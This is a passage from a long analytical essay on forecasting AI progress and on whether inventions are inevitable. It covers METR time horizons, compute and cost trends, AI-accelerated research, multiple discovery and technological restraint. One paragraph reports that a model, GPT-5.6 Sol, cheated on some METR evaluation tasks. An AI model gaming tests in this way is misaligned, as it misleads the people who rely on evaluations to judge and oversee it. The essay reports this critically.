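That difference matters for forecasts. In January 2026, the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed 24. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model with a horizon of about 12 hours came out in February.

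The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but an error like that shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so a forecast date moves by only about five months.

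But an even slope doesn't have to mean even progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range during 2024, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But this can't explain the whole acceleration, because the horizon has doubled about five times in the roughly 16 months since then.

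METR also has few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June 2026 it abandoned its attempt to settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

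### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR chose tasks that a computer can grade, which excludes much of the work in most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. For 1 September, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own estimate for its internal research work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes, so the benchmark figure was 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

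A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmarks by only a little under two years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap grew between June and October, because horizons on real work rose much more slowly than the forecasts. If the gap keeps growing, the METR line has the wrong slope for predicting when AI will take over jobs, but four months of data from one company can't yet establish that trend.

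METR has started to test messier work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies improve their models through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer.

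### Computing power and the price of a score

Two other curves come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. The first tracks the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch estimates that this total grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth has slowed, but it is still faster than Moore's law ever was.

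Chip sales can slow well before a shortage appears, because old chips keep working. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stayed flat, the total stock of chips would still grow by about 90% in the first year, 50% in the second and 30% in the third. A decision to stop expanding would therefore take a few years to fully affect the available computing power.

Epoch's second line tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) reports that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, while the average rate would give a 47-fold fall over 18 months, so single examples can mislead.

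This line starts only after somebody has reached the score, usually at great expense, and it shows how cheaply others can then match it. Some do this by training a small model on a large model's answers. If companies stopped paying for larger models, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper for a while, but nobody could tell from this line when the next ability would arrive.

### Where the growth comes from

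Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to divide the task-length trend into its inputs. They assume that the horizon depends on *effective computing power*, the computing power C used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result counts as a doubling of A. Their estimates give

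growth in horizon = 0.45 × (growth in C + growth in A)

with growth measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm. A seven-month doubling time is a growth of 1.19 a year, so effective computing power must grow by about 2.6. They estimate that algorithms supply 1.27 of this, or a 3.5-fold gain each year. That leaves 1.35 for training, or about 3.9-fold a year.

Training can grow because chips get cheaper or because companies spend more. If computing per dollar doubles every year and a half, as it has on Kurzweil's own recent figures, the division looks like this:

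| Source | Yearly gain | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.5-fold | 48% |
| Bigger budgets | 2.4-fold | 34% |
| More computing per dollar | 1.6-fold | 18% |

These shares are rough estimates, since the 95% range for the gain from algorithms alone runs from 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Even so, Kurzweil's curve seems to account for less than a fifth of the growth behind AI, the technology he is best known for predicting.

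Budgets depend most directly on decisions that people have to keep making. A company that spent 2.4 times as much this year as last must multiply its spending by 2.4 again next year to stay on the same growth curve, and it soon needs outside money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Lenders and shareholders are counting on future customers, and they can change their minds within a quarter.

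Chips depend on even fewer organisations. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC buys its most advanced printing machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Governments influence who gets the chips, as the United States did in 2022 when it restricted sales to China, and local authorities decide whether a data centre gets land and electricity.

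Researchers account for less of the budget, but their numbers have also multiplied. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Algorithmic discoveries can't be taken back once everyone knows them, but the trend needs new ones every year, and researchers make them by running experiments on the same costly chips.

### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill and colleagues describe that dependence with an equation from the economics of growth:

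yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The growth rate of algorithm quality, A, is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where E is the computing power spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This resembles the effort equation for Moore's law, with experiments in place of researchers. As algorithms improve, the denominator rises, so growth stays steady only if experiments expand fast enough to keep up. The logarithm of A then grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E.

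If companies keep dividing their computing power between experiments and training in the same proportions, everything on the right of the first equation grows in step with total computing power, so the horizon must too. If growth in computing power falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale, the horizon's doubling time doubles.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. The horizon rose with computing power in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened a little at the top. They don't consider two families decisive evidence.

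They then used OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old seven-month trend, AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029, but on OpenAI's plans it would take until 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow years. If the flattening at the top is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

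The forecast assumes that experiments, not people, limit research. With human researchers added to the equation, halving the growth in computing would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, rather than 50%.

The projected dates have since changed. On the 129-day trend, models would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability around June 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins, so the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone. The horizon's growth also sped up while growth in chip sales slowed, which doesn't fit well with strict proportionality. But worldwide chip sales differ from one company's research computing, and companies may have gained a one-off boost by moving more of their computing into reinforcement learning.

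Under the model, if companies spent the same amount every year and only computing per dollar improved, the old seven-month doubling time for task length would stretch to about 20 months. A hundredfold gain in task length would then take about eleven years instead of four.

### Would language models have come anyway?

GPT-4 appeared two years after sufficient computing power became available, which Barnett and colleagues take as a sign that the model arrived about when it had to. Drago replies that people made several surprising choices along the way. In 2017 Google published the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Most of its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed, and the investment boom followed ChatGPT's release.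 Drago concludes that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

The two-year gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that wants the best model usually trains the largest one it can afford. Each year's best model will therefore appear soon after the computing power to train it becomes available. Testing whether hardware set the date requires an invention that didn't need the biggest computer of its time, such as the transformer. Google trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight chips. The best chips of 2012 were roughly a third as fast, so a team willing to train for longer could probably have built something similar about five years earlier. During those years, people lacked the idea or a reason to look for it.

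That supports Drago on timing, but five years is much less than decades. Other laboratories were also close behind. Google had a conversational language model, LaMDA, in 2021, before ChatGPT. This suggests that without OpenAI there would still have been chatbots in the laboratory, though perhaps not one with a hundred million users a few months after its release. LaMDA isn't fully independent evidence, because Google and OpenAI had read each other's papers.

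Secret methods would separate the two readings better, because we can time how long other laboratories take to match them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later. This favours Barnett and colleagues, although DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's model that such a model was possible. The best evidence would be whether others independently found a method that one laboratory had used for years without outsiders knowing it existed. Companies have records of such methods but rarely release them.

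According to Epoch's data, sales of AI computing power grew sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and much more slowly afterwards. This surge fits Drago's view that ChatGPT changed how much people were willing to spend. If hardware had simply become cheap enough, sales would have risen more smoothly. The surge doesn't show how long it would have taken a different product to convince investors if ChatGPT hadn't been released.

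Drago also notes that experts' estimates of the time left until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. The change shows how surprised the experts were, but it doesn't show whether people's choices moved the date or the experts had misjudged it.

### When AI does the research

So far, people have done most of the work behind these curves. If AI takes over that work, Thiel's claim that progress stops when everybody takes a nap may no longer be true.

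METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, which implies that without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

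Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Still, the result surprised people who had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

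Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Kurzweil's 2001 formula, which also assumed continued acceleration, is a warning against that extrapolation.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by the company's count, agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding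 tasks on the software that runs the models. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy".

The equation for algorithms gives an idea of where this could lead. In the version that includes researchers, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which research input is E^0.33 × L^0.67, where L is labour. Suppose agents supply nearly all the labour, and the amount they supply grows with effective computing power, A × C. Better algorithms then produce more labour, which produces better algorithms. With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if 0.67 × λ/β is greater than one. The estimate for λ/β is about 0.95, so the product is about 0.64. The difficulty of finding new ideas would grow faster than the agents' labour, and progress would slow down unless somebody kept adding chips.

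Each added chip would contribute more, however, if agents did the research. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.6 times as fast as computing power grows, compared with 0.95 times in the simpler model. The loop would sustain itself if λ/β reached 1.5. That threshold isn't far away, and nobody has measured the ratio precisely.

On these estimates, research by AI makes the field less dependent on engineers and more dependent on chips and the money to run them. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. This weakens Drago's argument that scarce talent can steer AI by refusing to work on it, because resignations do less harm to a company that can buy research labour by the hour. It also gives more power to whoever approves the budget, so fewer people would have to agree to stop the work or to continue it.

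People who follow the field closely disagree about how soon this will happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, he now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

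AI's performance in mathematics is a good guide to its performance in AI research if that research mostly consists of solving hard problems with checkable answers. But METR's staff found the models weaker at choosing which problems to solve, so mathematics is a poor guide if progress depends on that choice. If experienced researchers adopted AI-designed tests or research directions without knowing who proposed them, that would suggest the models can choose well.

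Erdil and his two co-founders at Mechanize also wrote that full automation is inevitable. But his median date leaves about 14 years in which companies and governments will have to renew the budgets, and he can't infer their decisions from the claim that automation will eventually come.

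## If one group does not build it, will another?

How much an engineer changes by turning down a job depends largely on whether another group is about to build the same thing. The main evidence that another group is usually close behind is multiple discovery. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines this as two or more people independently arriving at a similar theory or invention, often at the same time.

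### The same discovery twice

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases of multiple discovery, in which people independently made the same discovery or invention. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor. By 1961, Robert Merton had found 261 cases. He noticed that scholars had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. Barnett and colleagues quote his view that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation".

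In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way to smelt aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and ran an electric current through it. Generators had recently made strong currents much cheaper, so it was a natural time to try. If either man had given up, the world would still have had the process that year. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany likewise ran their first jet engines within a year or so of each other in the late 1930s.

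People in isolated civilisations couldn't have copied each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a society that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet had irrigation, currency, taxes and a professional army. In mathematics, Seki Takakazu in Tokugawa Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland worked out the same unusual sequence of numbers, and their books came out in 1712 and 1713.

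These parallels suggest that societies with similar needs often reach similar solutions, but sometimes at very different times. Mesopotamians were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica. Drago adds that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state. He also mentions the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator from the second century BC, whose complexity nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD.

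Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Thiel could accept this conditional claim, because it leaves open whether anyone will pay attention to the problem.

### How often it happens

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because nobody has compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate.

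Hagstrom (1974) analysed a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics. About 1.2% said that a rival had already published what they were currently working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten to publication is about 2.5% per project. Over their careers, 63% had lost such a race at least once. This is consistent with the 2.5% estimate, since a scientist who takes on 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of losing at least one.

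Hill and Stein (2020) found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. They usually file each structure confidentially in a shared database before publishing it, so the records show when two teams were unknowingly working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

The rate for patents looks far lower. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million patents, a rate of 0.02%. This count probably misses many duplicates, since an inventor who sees a rival's application may give up. Clancy also estimates that inventors reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions over a later decade, based on how often examiners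 reject new applications because of old patents.

Clancy then uses the rate for scientific papers to make a rough forecast. If a scientist abandons an idea and there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54% to 67%. So an average paper seems to have less than an even chance of being replaced within two decades.

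Important ideas attract more researchers. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, only 12% of such ideas remain undiscovered after 20 years. Clancy concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge are fairly certain to be found, but the smaller ones that develop from them could turn out differently.

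Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, considered only major inventions, about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970, and searched the history of each for independent rivals. In 105 cases, or 55%, someone else had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, or 38%, someone else had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock made after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

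These numbers show that important inventions often have a backup. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes a stronger claim, that independent teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. The numbers don't support that, since Potter found no independent rival for 45% of the inventions he studied. His count also allows long gaps between rivals. It includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, although he almost certainly couldn't have built one that worked. Bell Labs applied for its own patent in 1948, and a backup that arrives 22 years later isn't much use to people who need the invention now.

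Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Lemley's remark that true one-off inventions often come from accidents fits this worry, since nobody else was trying to invent the same thing. Potter is less concerned, because his list has a high rate of multiples even though it includes some discoveries that people valued only later, such as electrical induction. He regards this as weak evidence, because he didn't count those discoveries separately from the rest.

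### Scientists cut off from each other

We usually cannot observe how long another group would have taken to make the same discovery. Other researchers hear about the first one and stop looking, but wars sometimes keep the news from reaching them.

During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year until the war ended. The scientists drifted toward different subjects instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

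During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that its mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Ione gives a similar example from physics. Russian researchers reported carbon nanotubes in the 1950s, but the credit went to groups that found them in the 1990s.

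Forty years is a long delay for a material that now has a whole field devoted to it, but the separation may have done less harm than these stories suggest. Clancy notes that when Soviet mathematics reached the United States, it had no obvious large effect on the quality of American work. Perhaps Americans had already learned of the most important results or found them independently.

### Wood, string and bicycles

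Some inventions appeared long after almost anyone could have made them. Howes's favourite example, in *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, comes from weaving. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the thread, from one hand to the other, so cloth wider than a weaver's reach needed two people. In 1733 John Kay patented a loom with a wooden box at each side to catch the shuttle and a string to jerk it across. It required no new science or special materials, yet weavers had reportedly worked for five thousand years without it.

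Howes thinks people often fail to innovate because the idea never occurs to them. At a conference he attended, name tags kept flipping over and hiding people's names. Only one of the hundreds of participants wrote their name on both sides.

There are other explanations for why the shuttle came so late. Kay's shuttle slides along a track on the swinging beater of a horizontal loom, which European weavers had used only since about the eleventh century, so in Europe the delay is closer to 700 years than 5,000. Yarn was also scarce. It took about four spinners to supply one weaver, so a faster loom would soon have stood idle. Some historians think a similar device appeared in southern France a year before Kay's. If so, two such inventions so close together, after centuries without one, would suggest that conditions had changed. But makers of wide cloth had long been paying two weavers per loom,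 and neither the shortage of yarn nor the later arrival of the horizontal loom explains why none of them tried using a string to drive the shuttle.

IEEE Spectrum points out that the low, chain-driven bicycle came more than half a century after the locomotive, a far more complicated machine. Crawford (2019) found that inventors had spent centuries trying to build human-powered carriages, which were too heavy. In 1817 the German baron Karl von Drais put two wheels in line and pushed himself along with his feet at up to 12 miles an hour. His machine was made mostly of wood, with iron tyres, and medieval craftsmen had both materials.

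In 2019 Crawford attributed the late invention of the bicycle mainly to a lack of spare wealth and a culture that didn't encourage invention. Poor roads don't explain the delay, because roads improved after bicycles became common, partly at the request of cyclists. Horses don't explain it either, since a horse cost more to buy and had to be fed. Materials are a more convincing explanation, because a comfortable and affordable bicycle needed precise chains, light metal frames and rubber tyres, but Crawford still wondered why nobody had experimented with something like Drais's machine earlier.

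By 2022 he had changed his mind. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, he measures the delay only from the point when an invention is technically possible and enough people would pay for it. After that, somebody still has to have the idea, find time and money, and work through the failures. By this standard he expects delays of several years today, decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries before that. Flag signals at sea, for example, weren't as late as they seem, because sailors needed telescopes to read them.

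Crawford says he can't immediately think of a delay his model doesn't explain. One reader replied that the model is hard to refute, since social conditions can account for any delay. The objection is fair, and Drago makes the same one to the claim of inevitability. Pedals would be a good test. Drais's machine was a fad across Europe in 1818 and 1819, and cranks were ancient, but pedal-driven bicycles took off only in the 1860s. Crawford could answer that the fad had ended and few people wanted to buy the machine. To check this, a historian would need to know how many people had tried to improve it in between and what went wrong.

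### Wheels without carts

Archaeologists have found small clay animals on wheels in Mexico, mostly from AD 900 to 1100, according to Wide Urban World (2014), whose author dug some up. People often call them toys, but according to Cabinet magazine's summary of *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica* (Diehl and Mandeville, 1987), they were more likely ritual objects, because people had buried them carefully in dedicated deposits. Either way, their makers understood wheels and axles, but nobody in Mesoamerica seems to have built a cart before the Spanish arrived.

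The usual explanation is that people had no suitable animals to pull carts, since their main domesticated animals were dogs and turkeys, and that much of the land is mountainous. Drago isn't satisfied with that explanation, because people can push handcarts and the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. He adds that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

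The llamas are his weakest example. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* explains that the most densely settled parts of the Andes were too steep for wheeled transport. Handcarts are a better example, but they came late elsewhere too. European builders seem to have done without wheelbarrows until about the twelfth century, thousands of years after their ancestors had carts. Mesoamericans, like Europeans with all their wheels, failed for a very long time to invent a simple and useful device, so the missing wheelbarrow doesn't show that they made an unusual choice.

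The clay animals also show that an idea can matter little by itself. Whoever made the first one had solved the mechanical problem, but at least four centuries later people still carried everything on their backs. By the time of the conquest, they had even stopped making the figures.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The *assembler* may be a modern example of a neglected invention. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) as a microscopic machine that would build things by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. A large number of assemblers could make almost any product, including more assemblers. These self-replicating nanomachines should exist by now according to Kurzweil's predictions, but they don't.

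An assembler may be impossible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that a mechanical hand made of atoms would be too thick to work at that scale, and that the atoms it was moving would stick to it. Drexler replied that his designs moved whole molecules instead of single atoms, and that cells already contain machines that assemble proteins piece by piece. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could do, and recommended experiments.

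Few people carried them out. The United States had launched a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but most of the money went to materials, electronics and chemistry. J. Storrs Hall blames established scientists, who had reason to protect their funding from a rival idea. Smalley's criticism may also have persuaded young chemists to work on something else, a sensible choice if he was right.

We therefore can't tell from the absence of assemblers whether physics prevents them or too little effort has gone into building them. If a thousand researchers worked on them for ten years and failed at every stage, that would be good evidence that physics prevents them. Meanwhile, people may be getting closer to assemblers by another route. In 1981 Drexler suggested designing new proteins as a first step. Biochemists can now do this, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.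 Most of them want to make medicines and enzymes, but some of their methods could help someone build an assembler later. Bostrom's completion conjecture relies on this kind of indirect progress.

### A thousand apples

A simple model produces both multiples and misses, even though they seem to support opposite views of history. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price presented it in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed it. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples. Some people will grab the same apple, so some apples will be left on the tree.

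If each possible discovery attracts λ independent discoverers on average, and they choose at random, the chance that exactly k people make it follows the *Poisson distribution*:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

When λ is 1, the chance that nobody makes a particular discovery is e^(−1), or 36.8%. Price compared the results with Merton's list of multiples:

| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
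|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 14 |

So 264 discoveries happen more than once and 368 don't happen at all. The numbers fit Merton's list well except in the last row.

Simonton used the model to argue that chance explains multiples better than the idea that discoveries are "in the air". If every discovery attracted five people on average, only 7 in 1,000 would go unmade, which is what a determinist would expect. But there would then be about twice as many discoveries with four discoverers as with two, whereas Merton's list has ten times as many with two as with four. Historians may have overlooked some third and fourth discoverers, but they would have had to overlook an enormous number to explain the difference.

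Potter's figures lead to a similar result. If 38% of the inventions that people made had more than one successful or nearly successful inventor, λ is about 0.9, and roughly 40% of comparable inventions would have gone unmade. No list of historic inventions can include the unmade ones, so their number depends entirely on the model.

The model's weakest assumption is that every discovery is equally attractive. Suppose half of them attract 1.8 people on average and the other half 0.2, so that the overall average is still one. Out of 1,000 discoveries, about 277 are then made more than once, nearly the same as before, but the number that nobody makes rises from 368 to 492. More than four-fifths of the missed discoveries are in the less attractive half. A historian looking only at the multiples would hardly notice the difference. This variation also helps explain the last row of the table, since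 a few very attractive discoveries draw far more people than they would if every discovery had the same average.

### How long a miss can last

Price's model covers one round of picking. The apples that people miss are still on the tree the next year, so a determinist can say that somebody will find them eventually. Whether that is true depends on how a technology's *invention rate*, the chance per year that someone builds it, changes over time. When the rates are small,

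chance that nobody ever builds it = e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …))

where r₁ is the rate in the first year, r₂ in the second, and so on. If the rates add up to infinity, someone is certain to build it. If they add up to a finite number, it may never exist. The following figures are illustrations:

| Invention rate | Unbuilt after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Never built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
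| 10% every year | 14% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1% every year | 82% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| 10% at first, shrinking by a tenth each year | 42% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

In the last row, the rates are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, which add up to exactly one. The technology will have one independent builder on average over all of time, so its chance of never existing is e^(−1), the same as an apple's chance of staying on the tree. Most of the chance of it being built comes early, so if nobody has built it after 50 years, it is very unlikely that anyone will.

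The completion conjecture assumes that general progress keeps the rate constant or raises it. The fields Thiel describes as discouraged resemble the last row because their rate falls as people leave them.

In structural biology, a better tool raised the rate for many proteins at once. With only 2.9% of proteins attracting two teams, the Poisson model implies that about 94% would attract none, and biologists had in fact worked out the shapes of only a tiny share of known proteins by experiment. Then in 2022 Google DeepMind released its tool's predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists had catalogued. No team had been working on the structures of most of them.

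Neural network research was also discouraged for a time, but it recovered when computing became cheap. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a neglected technology to stay unbuilt. If the chance that someone revives an empty field stays at 1% a year, someone eventually will. A technology can stay unbuilt forever only if the chance of a revival keeps shrinking.

The average wait for such a revival would be a century, though. In a more extreme example, the rate is 10% in the first year, 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third, and so on. These rates add up to infinity, so the technology is certain to arrive eventually, but there is a 47% chance that nobody has built it after a thousand years.

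For most technologies with large, obvious markets, it seems better to assume a steady or rising rate. Crawford points out that there are far more researchers than there used to be, with more money and faster communication. Those advantages help least where few people see a reason to look. Bans also push rates down, but they have to stay effective even though people want the technology.

### What one builder changes

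Suppose ten independent groups are working on a technology and each has an invention rate of 5% a year. Together they need two years on average. If one group quits, the other nine need 2.2 years, a delay of less than three months. With only two groups, the average wait is ten years, and it doubles to twenty if one quits. If there is only one group and it quits, the technology can't arrive until another group starts work on it.

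Real groups influence each other. An ambitious builder can raise everyone's rate, as IBM did with disk drives. The rate can also fall if a leading group gives up and investors conclude that the technology doesn't work. The arithmetic for ten groups may therefore understate how much one of them matters.

Customers can be harder to replace than inventors. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit separately, so its invention didn't depend on either of them. But early chips were expensive, and Drago credits the Apollo programme with giving them a stable market. Without Apollo, the armed forces would probably have bought chips for missiles, but the industry might have grown more slowly at first.

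A builder can also affect the form of a technology. Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot each developed a way to take photographs. Daguerre's method produced a single picture on a metal plate, while Talbot's paper negative could produce many prints. Without Talbot, people would still have had photography in 1839, but perhaps no way to make multiple prints of a photograph for some years.

Even when a weapon and the defence against it are both certain to arrive, one builder may change which comes first. Deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others is called *differential technological development*. If the weapon and the defence each have an arrival rate of 10% a year, the defence has an even chance of coming first. Doubling the defence's rate raises that chance to two in three.

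## Can societies decline a technology they could build?

Barnett and colleagues argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". A case counts as restraint, and can test this claim, only if somebody stood to gain from the technology and people who could have built or used it chose to hold back.

Penicillin, for example, fails this test because neglect, not a decision against the drug, delayed its development. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though some 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

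AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, covering only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Even such a case counts against Barnett and colleagues only if the gain would have been large and quick and could not have come from anything else.

### What people have given up

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks societies commonly hold back technologies they could pursue. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have restrained out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.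 Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

Her list is a set of guesses, as she makes clear, but her colleagues have studied three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises what they found:

- **Geoengineering**, which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
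- **Nuclear power** faces bans in some countries and costly rules in others. Safety oversight has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

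In all three cases, social norms were a major reason societies declined the technology. An oil executive who paid for a private geoengineering project, for example, would look like a villain. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

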